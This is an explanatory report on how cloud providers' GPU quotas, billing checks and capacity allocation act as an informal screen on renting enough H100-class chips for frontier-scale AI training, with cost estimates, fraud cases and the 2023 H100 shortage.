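# GPU quotas and capacity allocation as an informal screen on access to AI chips

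## Renting AI chips, and how many a frontier training run needs

Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, limit how many AI chips each customer may use. A new account usually starts with a low limit, and the customer has to ask for more. The largest blocks of chips mostly go to customers who sign for months or years and pay part of the bill in advance. Providers adopted these practices because of fraud, unpaid bills and a shortage of hardware. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips at once, and the practices may make it hard for a customer whom no provider knows to rent that many, even where no law prevents it. Whether they do depends partly on how many chips a large training run takes and what it costs to rent them.

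### The chips and the companies that rent them out

The usual standard of comparison for AI chips is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. GPUs were first built to draw images, but they have thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel, which also suits them to the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training a neural network. The term "H100-class GPU" covers the H100 and data-center chips of similar or greater power, such as Nvidia's later H200, B200 and B300.

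Researchers measure a training run by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 running at a realistic speed would need about 800 years to do that many. It would also run out of memory, because it holds 80 gigabytes and a common training method keeps about 16 bytes for every parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). A model with a trillion parameters would therefore fill the memory of 200 H100s before processing any training text.

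So developers split the work across many GPUs. In the simplest scheme, each group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text and computes how each parameter should change. The groups then average their results and update their copies. A run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. Each step must wait for the previous step's averages, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Each H100 in an eight-GPU server can exchange data with the others at up to 900 gigabytes a second, but a typical training cluster gives each GPU only about 50 gigabytes a second between servers.

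A thousand GPUs rented across many accounts and data centers to get around a limit are far less useful for training one model than a thousand in one well-connected cluster. One job can run across several clusters with good engineering and fast links between the sites. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, mentions this as one way for developers to keep scaling up.

Two kinds of company rent out these clusters. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and GPUs are one of hundreds of products they offer. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are newer and mainly rent out GPUs. Both commonly offer servers with eight GPUs. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) describes AWS servers that hold up to eight H100s or H200s and come in clusters of up to 20,000 GPUs.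 Customers can rent on demand, by the hour and with no commitment, or take reserved capacity, which the provider sets aside for a fixed period. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, includes a price index that covers terms from on-demand to five years.

Enough AI chips for a large training run exist outside the leading AI developers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is not for rent or is already committed to other uses, and an outsider's chances of getting chips depend on how the owners allocate them.

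### Quota, capacity and money

A customer can't rent H100s if their account has too little quota, the provider has no free capacity, or they can't pay.

A quota, which providers also call a service limit, is the most of a resource that an account may use at once. Providers usually set it separately for each region and type of machine. A customer can request a higher limit, but the provider's staff or an automatic rule can turn the request down.

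Capacity is hardware that is installed and free at a given place and time. Quota is only permission to request hardware, so an account with a quota of 800 GPUs can request 800 and get none. Such a request fails because other customers already hold the machines or because the provider is keeping them for someone else.

Then comes money. At this point the provider can reject a customer who fails a credit check or cannot put down the deposit.

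Only quota review assesses the customer, and even there the provider may care mainly about whether the customer will pay. A provider with spare capacity would rent to a stranger who has a high quota and a valid card, while a provider with none turns away respectable universities. The order of the obstacles also depends on scale. A customer renting one server encounters the quota first, on a web page, but a customer renting a thousand talks to a sales team, and a signed contract normally includes the necessary quota. In the shortage of 2026, even finding a seller was hard. SemiAnalysis, which helps AI laboratories find clusters, compared the search to trying to buy drugs.

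### From FLOP to GPUs, hours and dollars

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a standard format for training. Real runs reach only part of that, because GPUs spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose a cluster reaches 40% and the run lasts 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each GPU then delivers

989 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

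A GPU-hour is one GPU rented for one hour, so each GPU in a 90-day run accounts for 2,160 GPU-hours. Dividing the run's total GPU-hours by 2,160 gives the number of GPUs it needs.

In mid-October 2026, H100s rented for $2.74 per GPU-hour according to an index of actual neocloud deals, while the median advertised rate across 36 listings from 34 providers was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Hyperscalers' list prices are much higher. IntuitionLabs cites Google Cloud's on-demand price of $88.49 an hour for an eight-GPU H100 server, or about $11.06 per GPU.

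| Size of run | H100s for 90 days | Eight-GPU servers | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $11.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 41 | 0.7 million | $1.9 million | $7.8 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 406 | 7 million | $19 million | $78 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 4,060 | 70 million | $192 million | $777 million |

The last column is close to an upper limit, since a customer of that size would negotiate a discount. At the median advertised rate, the 10²⁶ run would cost about $248 million. These sums exclude staff, data, failed attempts and the smaller experiments that come before a large run.

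Renting is also much cheaper than buying for a group that wants to train one large model and has no use for the chips afterwards. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a 2025 analysis from a Washington think tank, estimates that 50,000 H100s cost roughly $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, 32,500 would cost about $810 million, not including buildings, power and networking.

The GPU count depends on the assumed utilization and numerical precision. The 10²⁶ run needs about 43,000 GPUs at 30% utilization and about 26,000 at 50%. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 performs twice as fast, could nearly halve the number if the developer can keep training stable at the lower precision.

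Newer chips also reduce the number needed. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. By that measure, CSIS equates 50,000 H100s with about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 GB300s, so 32,500 H100s would correspond to about 14,300 B200s or 8,600 GB300s. The GB300 figure is probably too low for ordinary training, because that chip's high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

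The easiest way to need fewer GPUs is to train for longer. Doubling the run to 180 days halves the number of GPUs but keeps the GPU-hours the same, so the cost stays roughly the same too. The largest AWS cluster that IntuitionLabs describes has 20,000 GPUs. If they were all H100s, a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take about 146 days. A 10²⁵ FLOP run would use a sixth of the same cluster for 90 days.

### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP stand in late 2026

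Developers mostly keep their training computation secret, so figures for the frontier combine disclosures with outsiders' estimates. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the assumptions above, that would take about 162,500 H100s running for 90 days and cost about $960 million at the neocloud price. Epoch also found that the computation used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had grown at that pace after Grok 4, they would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

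Anthropic's figures are far lower. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported his statement. The figure covers the first, largest stage of training as well as reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the company credits fast progress in algorithms.

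A few days earlier, EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had associated leading frontier models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. The two statements can both be roughly right, since "most" leaves room for a few much larger models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, reads it that way and thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a successor whose training the company has put off until January 2027. These are informed guesses. McCandlish's statement deserves more weight than Sacks's or Nesov's figures because he works where the runs take place, but it doesn't give the size of the largest run.

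10²⁶ FLOP now appears to be toward the lower end of the frontier range. It is enough to train some of the best models of 2026, but less than the largest run on record used. It is therefore reasonable to use 10²⁶ FLOP as a working figure for frontier-scale training, and 32,500 H100s for 90 days as a working figure for what an aspiring frontier developer has to rent.

Training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are no longer rare. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had counted over 30 models above that threshold by 2025, the first of which was GPT-4. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ FLOP as the threshold for regulating large developers' models, because a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable ones. Sacks objects that the lower threshold would burden smaller companies.

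The same progress in algorithms affects rationing. The LessWrong user backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for any plan to control AI by watching large clusters, since dangerous models might soon need only clusters that nobody watches. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it still takes 10²⁶. His reply holds for now, but each further gain in efficiency lowers that number. A 10²⁶ run requires an order for 4,060 servers, which would be a major deal for nearly any provider, but a 10²⁵ run requires only 406, which a well-funded start-up could afford at about $19 million.

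Either sum is small for an established laboratory. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Renting enough H100s for a 10²⁶ run at the neocloud price would take about 2% of that. The same rental would have taken over 40% of the $433 million the company spent in all of 2023.

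### What counts as an informal screen

An informal screen is a commercial practice that keeps some customers from getting large amounts of computing power, although no law requires it. Quotas, sales teams' choices and demands for advance payment can all have this effect, even if nobody intends it. CSIS writes that cloud companies "operate on economic logic, not national security priorities". A practice meant to avoid bad debts can still stop someone who would have misused the chips, but companies can also drop it once it is no longer profitable.

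GPU quotas and capacity allocation can affect customers in two ways. The provider can refuse a customer, who then trains a smaller model, looks elsewhere or gives up. Or it can approve the customer only after getting a legal name, a bank account, a contact person and perhaps a description of the work. Requiring these details stops no one directly, but it leaves a record that the provider or a government can use later, and it may deter people who would rather not leave one.

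The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor dropped that May, is a legal example of both effects. According to CSIS, the rule capped most countries' imports at 49,901 H100-equivalents each through 2027. It also required companies with a general authorization to check who their customers were and to notify the authorities when they trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Buyers in the capped countries could get up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a license, enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days.

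A provider's quota counts the GPUs a customer is using at one moment and isn't based on any such figure. The computation used to train a model depends on the number of GPUs multiplied by how long they run. A customer with 1,625 H100s and 180 days can do the same 10²⁵ FLOP as one with 3,250 and 90 days. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

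## Before 2022: default limits on new accounts and requests to raise them

Cloud companies were already limiting new accounts when few of their customers wanted GPUs for AI. Until October 2019, AWS limited how many instances (rented virtual machines) of each type an account could run, with a maximum of 20 on-demand instances (Beer, 2019, *AWS vCPU-based On-Demand EC2 instance limits*). The limits applied separately in each region, a group of data centers in one area such as Frankfurt. Every new instance type added another limit, and Quinn (2019), in *What the hell is a vCPU-based on-demand service limit?*, counted 261 per region. Quinn, a consultant who helps companies reduce their AWS bills, thought the limits had once made sense because they kept customers from running up a huge bill by typing an extra zero.

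AWS (2019) replaced them with five broader limits and began moving all remaining accounts over on October 24, 2019. The new limits count vCPUs (virtual central processing units), which are shares of a machine's ordinary processors. One limit covers standard machines, and the other four cover specialized families, including the P family of GPU machines. Quinn called the specialized families "premium-flavored snake oil for machine learning purposes" and thought almost nobody should use them.

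AWS's default limit for GPU machines was higher in 2019 than it is now. Cloudsoft's *AWS EC2 On-Demand Instance Limits* (2019), a guide from a company that manages AWS accounts for its customers, lists a default of 1,152 vCPUs for standard machines and 128 for the P family. The P-family limit was enough for two servers, each with eight V100s, Nvidia's leading data-center GPU at the time. Actual limits could differ widely from these defaults. One of Cloudsoft's lightly used accounts had 804 P-family vCPUs after the changeover, enough to spend $239,000 a month. A newer account got only 5 standard vCPUs, and AWS raised that to 640 when Cloudsoft asked for 100.

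### Shared hardware, surprise bills and fraud

AWS's *Introducing Service Quotas* (2019) says the limits are meant to keep the service reliable for everyone and protect customers from accidental spending. On-demand customers share a pool of machines, so if one account could start 10,000 of them without warning, other customers' requests would fail until the provider installed more. Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* also describes quotas as a way to protect other users from unforeseen spikes in usage.

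The accidents mostly happen when a script starts too many machines or someone forgets to turn machines off. An AWS support agent told Cloudsoft that the limits "decrease the likelihood of large bills due to sudden, unexpected spikes", and AWS gives owners of new accounts nearly the same explanation.

Microsoft is the most direct about fraud. Its *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning* gives the purposes of quotas as preventing "budget overruns due to fraud" and respecting Azure's capacity limits. Microsoft also calls a quota a credit limit, which fits because on-demand customers use the computing first and pay later. AWS normally bills monthly, but its customer agreement lets it bill more often if it suspects fraud or thinks the customer may not pay.

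Suppose someone opens an account with a stolen card, obtains 64 GPUs at $4 an hour and runs them over a long weekend of 72 hours. The unpaid bill is

64 × $4 × 72 = $18,432.

If nobody notices until the end of a 30-day month, the bill is $184,320. A quota of one GPU would limit the weekend's bill to $288, and a quota of zero would prevent any charge. The provider loses less than the billed amount if the GPUs would otherwise have been idle, and close to all of it if a paying customer would have used them. At the prices Cloudsoft used in 2019, the old default of 128 P-family vCPUs let a new account run up charges of about $38,000 a month in each region.

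Cryptocurrency mining is an obvious use for stolen computing. Miners compete to verify a currency's transactions by running huge numbers of calculations, and the winners receive new coins. Miners can therefore make money without a product or customers, and they don't need to be efficient if someone else pays for the machines.

The case of Charles Parks, a Nebraska man, shows how this worked. Between January and August 2021 he obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, in *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (2025). Mining at that rate would lose money for anyone who paid for the computing. Parks registered many accounts under different names and companies. He also persuaded the providers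 to raise his limits, telling one that he was building an online training company and wanted "to serve 10,000 students simultaneously". Neither the company nor the students existed. The same office's *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024) adds that the providers also let him defer payment. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

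*Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington, 2019) describes an earlier, larger case. It alleges that Ho Jun Jia opened accounts at AWS and Google Cloud with stolen identities, including that of a prominent California video-game developer, and tricked the providers into giving him more computing power and deferred billing. He allegedly used more than $5 million of computing without paying between October 2017 and February 2018, and was briefly one of AWS's largest users by data volume. The developer's finance staff paid some of the bills before anyone detected the fraud. These are allegations from an indictment, but they resemble what Parks later admitted.

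In both cases, prosecutors described reviewers raising the limits of a customer who was lying to them. Impersonating someone with a good reputation apparently helped, which is a weakness in any system that relies on reputation. Both schemes were far smaller than a frontier training run. Ho's $5 million is about 6% of the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at Google Cloud's on-demand price, and 0.6% of the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. A miner can also spread the work over dozens of accounts and regions because the machines don't need to exchange much data, but a large training run can't easily be split that way.

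### Quotas for H100-class GPUs in 2026

All three of the largest hyperscalers still use default quotas, but they count different things.

| Provider | What the quota counts | Where it applies | H100 quota of a new account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | vCPUs, with one total for the whole P family | One account in one region | 0 |
| Google Cloud | GPUs of each model, plus a cap on GPUs of all models together | One project; the per-model quotas are regional and the cap is worldwide | No published figure; users report a worldwide cap of 0 |
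| Azure | vCPUs in each machine family, plus a total for all families | One subscription in one region | Depends on the type of subscription; can be 0 |

AWS's H100 servers belong to the P family. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default quota of 0 vCPUs for that family and 5 for standard machines. AWS gives customers in China the same figures. Customers can't avoid this limit by using Spot instances, which are cheaper machines that AWS can take back at short notice, because AWS's *Spot Instance quotas* also lists a default of 0 for the P family in the company's main regions.

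AWS sets a default limit of zero for every specialized server family, including servers with very large memories, which are of little use for mining cryptocurrency or training AI models. Specialized servers are expensive, and AWS has fewer of them than standard ones, so either cost or scarcity could explain the default.

Google Cloud's quotas apply to a project, which is a container for a customer's machines and data. A customer who wants H100s needs quota for that model in the chosen region and enough room under a worldwide cap on all GPUs. New accounts and projects start with such a cap. Google's list of allocation quotas doesn't include its size, but hamy.xyz's *Google Cloud* (2020) reported an error message showing a limit of 0, and customers have since posted the same figure on Google's forum. Google offers standard on-demand quota for the H100 but not for the newer H200, B200, GB200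 or GB300, which customers can get only through quotas for committed use or for machines that Google may interrupt.

Azure sets quotas per subscription, a billing arrangement, and a customer can hold several subscriptions. In each region, Microsoft limits the total vCPUs across a subscription's machines and the vCPUs in each machine family, and a request for machines has to fit within both limits. The starting limits depend on the subscription type. Valohai's *Requesting more Azure virtual machine quota*, a help page from a company that sells machine-learning software, warns that high-end GPU machines may have no quota by default. Customers on a free trial can't get an increase until they upgrade, according to Microsoft's *Azure subscription and service limits, quotas, and constraints*.

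Because each quota applies to one account, project or subscription, a customer might try to multiply it by opening more of them. AWS's customer agreement allows one account per email address, with some exceptions, and forbids using the service in ways meant to get around quotas. Google limits the number of projects, and its *How to request more project quota* lists earlier use and previous penalties for abuse among the factors Google considers when a customer asks for more. Google's Trust & Safety team answers these requests. Google may ask for a payment first, and may look more closely at requests for more than 50 projects. Parks's many accounts suggest that such rules slow a determined person but don't always stop one, since new email addresses are free.

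### A request for 64 H100s

AWS's eight-H100 server counts as 192 vCPUs. A customer who wants 64 H100s needs eight servers, and therefore

8 × 192 = 1,536 vCPUs.

The old default of 128 vCPUs would not have covered one server. AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* recommends adding 10% to 30% to the expected use, which would bring the request to between 1,690 and 2,000 vCPUs. The quota would apply in only one region, so a customer who wanted to be able to start the servers in either of two regions would have to apply twice.

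Because AWS counts vCPUs, a reviewer who approves a request for one chip also approves the more powerful chips in the same family. A server with eight B200s counts as 192 vCPUs, the same as one with eight H100s, so a quota of 1,536 vCPUs covers 64 of either chip. By the CSIS conversion, 64 B200s are equivalent to about 145 H100s. AWS tells customers that they can switch between machines in a family once they have the quota, and gives the example of replacing two older P-family servers with one eight-B200 server. Google's quotas count GPUs of a particular model, so they don't have this gap.

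The customer makes the request in AWS's quota console by choosing the region and the quota named "Running On-Demand P instances" and entering the new total. The customer can also explain what the machines are for in a use-case box. AWS's advice on filling it in is mostly technical. For example, AWS advises customers who want to test several machines to name the types and say whether they will run at the same time or one after another.

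AWS approves small quota increases automatically and sends larger requests to its support staff, who may ask for more detail. They can reject a request if they find the use case unclear, or approve only part of it. If they granted 1,000 vCPUs, for instance, the customer could run five servers with 40 GPUs in total. AWS says an increase may take a couple of days to come into effect.

Google relies more on automation, and says that automated systems evaluate most requests. Google Cloud's *GPU quota*, which covers H100 machines with extra protection for confidential data, tells customers to enter the number of GPUs they want in a region, submit the form, and then do the same for the worldwide cap. The instructions don't mention describing the work. Google emails the result, and may tell customers whose requests fail how to try again. Some customers can't submit a number at all. On one account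 with a limit of zero, the form asked for a new value "between 0 and 0" and told the user to contact the sales team, according to a post titled *How to increase Nvidia T4 CPUs quota for new paid users?*.

On Azure, customers apply through the web portal or open a support request, and Microsoft reviews large or unusual requests manually. In a thread on the company's forum, *Request GPU Startup classification + GPU quota for Azure ML training* (Onyango, 2026), a Microsoft moderator told one applicant to give a short business justification and expect an answer in two to seven days.

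The web forms suit requests of roughly this size. The 406 servers for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need 77,952 vCPUs of AWS quota, and the 4,060 servers for a 10²⁶ run would need 779,520. Orders that large go through a sales team instead.

### Billing history and the type of account

A customer's record with the provider seems to matter more than anything written on the form. AWS says, in its guide *Service Quotas* (2026) and elsewhere, that a new or barely used account may have a lower quota than the published default. Since a GPU quota can't go below zero, this mainly affects ordinary machines, but it shows how AWS treats customers it doesn't know. AWS also raises on-demand quotas automatically as customers use more. It advises new customers to build up activity and use at least 90% of some smaller quotas before asking for more.

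That works badly for a quota of zero, because a customer can't build up any GPU use without a GPU. To save customers the trouble of applying, Google Cloud offers a tool that monitors an account's use and requests an increase, typically of 10% to 20%, when the account approaches its limit. This has the same problem, because a percentage increase leaves a quota of zero unchanged. A new customer has to build a record by renting other things, such as ordinary processors and storage.

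Google's forum has many complaints from people who got stuck at this point. Klyanchin (2020), in *Unable to increase GPU quota*, applied several times and got a refusal within about ten seconds each time. Support told him that he had "insufficient billing history". He made a payment to create some, waited 48 hours and got another refusal. Support then sent him to the sales team, who didn't answer. Another user in the thread paid $10 at Google's request and still didn't get the increase. A Google support agent eventually listed some of the factors Google considers: a long billing history, past use, business needs and a proper justification.

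Google has rejected even small requests. In another post titled *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a user described an automatic rejection of a request for a single GPU. The user wanted it for 50 to 100 hours a month, at a cost of $35 to $140, to adapt a Korean text-to-speech model. In *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant*, a researcher with an educational grant couldn't go from one GPU to two. The researcher suspected that Google's system counted the lack of a commercial credit card against an account, which is plausible, though Google doesn't publish its criteria.

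Proof of identity doesn't necessarily help. *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey* (2025) describes a student who had a paid account and had verified their identity with Google, but still couldn't get any GPUs. The refusal makes more sense if the system estimates the risk of an unpaid bill or a sudden change in use than if Google mainly wants to know who its customers are, since proof of identity is little help in predicting either risk.

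Belonging to an organization may matter more. The contractor who posts as miend in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0* had a long billing history without missed payments and wanted only the cheapest GPU, for a short demonstration. Google's system refused the request, and the sales team said it couldn't help with a personal project. The contractor had never had trouble when requesting increases as part of larger teams. In *Urgent Help Needed*, an Australian developer reported a similar answer in 2025 from the sales team, which said it dealt only with businesses. Google's refusal messages usually end by referring the customer to sales, which is useful for companies but not for many individuals.

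According to a reply to miend's post, the automated system bases its decisions on how long the customer has used Google Cloud, whether the hardware is available, and other factors. Google keeps the full list secret so that people can't manipulate the process. It sometimes passes a request to a human reviewer, who can take unusual circumstances into account, and it may ask for payment in advance. Because hardware availability is a factor, applicants may be refused for reasons unrelated to them, especially in a shortage, when providers prefer existing customers.

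On Azure, the type of subscription can determine whether a customer gets access to GPUs. Neely (2026) reports in *Creating a subscription that can access GPU compute* that he had free credits from Microsoft's program for start-ups. He understood that they didn't cover GPUs and offered to pay by card, but Microsoft kept refusing because it classed each new subscription he created as a "benefits" account. A Microsoft moderator finally advised him to open a new account with a different email address and an ordinary subscription paid by card, and to apply again from there.

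Microsoft's staff don't seem to agree on when start-up subscriptions are eligible for GPUs. In January 2026 one moderator told Onyango, who was also in the start-up program, that Microsoft had to label his subscription a "GPU Startup" before he could request any GPUs. About two weeks later another moderator, citing the support team, said that start-up subscriptions were already eligible. Neely heard in March that they weren't. When Vo (2026) asked for A100s with sponsorship credits, a moderator recommended a manual review, as if the request might succeed. The outcome therefore probably depends a good deal on who handles the case.

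These posts are single cases from a badly skewed sample, since people are more likely to write to a forum when a provider refuses them. A staff guide from TU Delft, a Dutch university, gives a more favorable picture. New AWS accounts there start without access to GPU machines, but AWS usually handles a request to raise a quota in less than one working day. The guide's example concerns the G family, which has cheaper GPUs than the H100, and the university's IT staff deal with AWS when an increase costs money. Cloudsoft, which got more than six times what it asked for, was also a business. The posts show that Google and Microsoft sometimes refuse harmless requests for one or two GPUs, but not how often, and none of the people in them was trying to assemble thousands.

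The history requirement would be more a nuisance than an obstacle for a group planning a large run. One forum user believed that Google wants at least one or two months of paid bills and regular use of its other services. A group planning a 90-day run that costs $19 million could register a company, rent some ordinary servers and pay for them on time while it prepared its data. The requirement is harder on people who can't wait or who have no organization behind them, but few of them could afford a large run anyway.

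### What the reviewer learns about the customer

A customer needs a valid email address and means of payment to open an AWS account. The provider then records what the customer rents, in which regions, and whether the bills get paid. A quota request adds the type and number of machines and perhaps a few sentences about their purpose. Those sentences can be informative if the applicant is honest. Onyango wrote that he was training a vision model for shops, the Korean speech project's request included an estimate of its monthly hours, and Parks described his training company just as specifically.

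A reviewer could check such a story by looking at the company's website or asking for a contract with a client. It is unclear whether reviewers do this for ordinary requests, and at Google no person sees most of them. The questions on the forms also have little to do with the risks of a powerful model. Under the published instructions, customers don't have to say how large a model they will train, what data they will use or who will have access to the result.

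AWS's instructions also do not describe any check of the stated use after approval. AWS promises in its customer agreement not to access or use customers' content except as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law, and a customer's training data and model would normally count as content. Customers want this promise because many of them keep trade secrets or medical records on AWS's machines. It also means that AWS would not routinely open a customer's files to check whether a "vision model for shops" was something else.

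The provider can still use the GPU-hours on a customer's bill to set an upper limit on the computation that went into any model the customer trained with them. But if the customer used enough GPU-hours for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, the provider can't tell from the bill whether they went to training or to something else, such as serving chatbots to the public or running weather simulations.

Providers do follow up when something looks wrong. In the Parks case, they asked about questionable data usage and mounting unpaid balances, and he put them off. AWS can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably determines that the use could be fraudulent, poses a security risk or could harm other customers' systems. But Parks drew attention in large part because of his unpaid balances. If he had paid every month, it is hard to see why either provider would have asked about the 10,000 students.

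## 2022 and 2023: the H100 shortage and how providers chose their customers

For most of 2023 few providers had H100s to spare, even for customers with enough quota. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring start-ups, large companies and governments were trying to get the same hardware. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (Pascal, 2023) surveyed the market that summer through conversations with cloud executives, founders and engineers. By August, Azure and Google Cloud were effectively out of capacity for customers who wanted hundreds or thousands of H100s, and AWS was close.

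### Why there were too few H100s

An H100 combines a processor and five stacks of memory chips in one package. The stacks have to sit very close to the processor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, mounts the processor and the stacks side by side on a thin sheet of silicon that carries the connections between them, then fixes the sheet to a base. TSMC calls this packaging process CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

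Packaging and memory held up production of the H100. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), which SemiAnalysis published in July, found that TSMC's processor lines for that generation of chips were less than 70% busy because demand for PC and smartphone chips was weak. Nvidia ordered processors early and left them at TSMC, almost finished, until the packaging lines could take them. One South Korean company, SK Hynix, had more than 95% of the market for the type of memory in most H100s. Both packaging and memory already went mainly into AI chips, so the slump in phones and PCs freed up little capacity.

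Pascal estimated, based on a conversation, that an H100 took about six months to make, package and test. At that pace, a chip TSMC started on the day of ChatGPT's release would have been ready around June 2023. Some cloud companies had also ordered late, according to *AI Startups Face Compute Shortage*, an April 2023 newsletter item. eMarketer's *Big cloud server shortage could slow generative AI's breakneck pace* reported that Nvidia was two to three months behind on new orders for cloud server chips.

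Nobody knew exactly how large the shortage was. Pascal added up guesses for the main buyers and got 432,000 H100s, worth about $15 billion, but warned that the total counted some chips twice. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to increase shipments of the chip to more than 400,000 a quarter, but also expected it to remain sold out until early 2024. If both figures are about right, the excess demand equaled about one quarter's shipments at that rate, so the shortage would delay buyers by months rather than years. But a cloud executive told Pascal that scarcity led companies to hoard GPUs, which made them scarcer.

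### From the web form to the waiting list

Hebbia, a start-up that makes productivity software, used to get more GPU servers by asking its cloud provider. By August 2023, its contacts at the cloud companies either didn't answer or put it on a four-month waiting list, chief executive George Sivulka said in *The desperate hunt for AI boom's most indispensable prize*, a New York Times story carried by Deccan Herald. He began asking customers and other acquaintances to plead his case.

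The large clouds had started limiting access in the spring. An extract from The Information in Slashdot's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google* lists those three companies and Oracle. A founder quoted there said start-ups could perhaps get one server, "but there's no way they're going to get five". Providers set this kind of limit according to how many machines they have left, although it may look like a quota.

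Customers with an approved quota could still get an error when they tried to start a server. *Competitive Landscape*, a 2024 working paper from the UK Competition and Markets Authority's cloud market investigation, notes that on-demand computing comes with no guarantee of availability. TechInsights' *Cloud Accelerators Are Abundant; Just One GPU is in Scarce Supply* reports hourly checks, over one week, of which AI chips were available in which AWS regions. It found most types widely available but H100 servers scarce, and advised customers to reserve them in advance.

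Large orders went through salespeople. In Pascal's account, a founder who wanted many H100s would ask the three large clouds, learn that no big allocation was available, and then try Oracle or neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda. A start-up that ordered 5,000 H100s might get between 2,000 and 4,000 of them after four or five months and the rest after about six. The full cluster could do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a frontier-scale run in 2023. The Competition and Markets Authority gives a lead time of six to nine months for reserved computing. A start-up investor told the New York Times that waiting lists were as long as nine months, and the newspaper reported that some stretched to almost a year.

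Prices rose too. According to *GPU Shortage Intensifies*, H100s that originally cost about $33,000 were resold on eBay for $40,000 to $51,000. Pascal estimated that a new server with eight H100s cost roughly $360,000 to $380,000. Rents varied widely. *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* reported late in 2023 that CoreWeave's H100 prices started at $4.76 an hour, while a new provider, Voltage Park, charged start-ups and researchers $1.89. At CoreWeave's price, the GPU-hours for a 10²⁵ FLOP run would have cost about $33 million, compared with $19 million in October 2026.

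Buyers wanted more chips than Nvidia had at the prices it charged, so Nvidia had to choose among them, as did the cloud companies it supplied. If Nvidia had raised its prices until demand matched supply, the chips would have gone to the highest bidders, but Pascal thought it was doing this only to some extent.

### How Nvidia divided the chips among clouds

Nvidia gave each cloud company an allocation, but a company could get more chips by naming the customer who would use them. In Pascal's example, Azure might ask for 10,000 H100s for its general cloud or for 10,000 that would all go to Inflection, a start-up building chatbots. If Nvidia was excited about Inflection, it would generally supply those chips on top of Azure's normal allocation. It preferred well-known brands and start-ups with "strong pedigrees". Sumability's *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers' Customers*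 (2023), a short news summary, reports that Nvidia also asked small cloud companies for their customers' names, which would let it favor particular start-ups.

Nvidia was therefore finding out who was about to receive thousands of AI chips, which a regulator might also want to know. But its reasons appear to have been commercial, as it wanted to back companies that were likely to grow and buy more.

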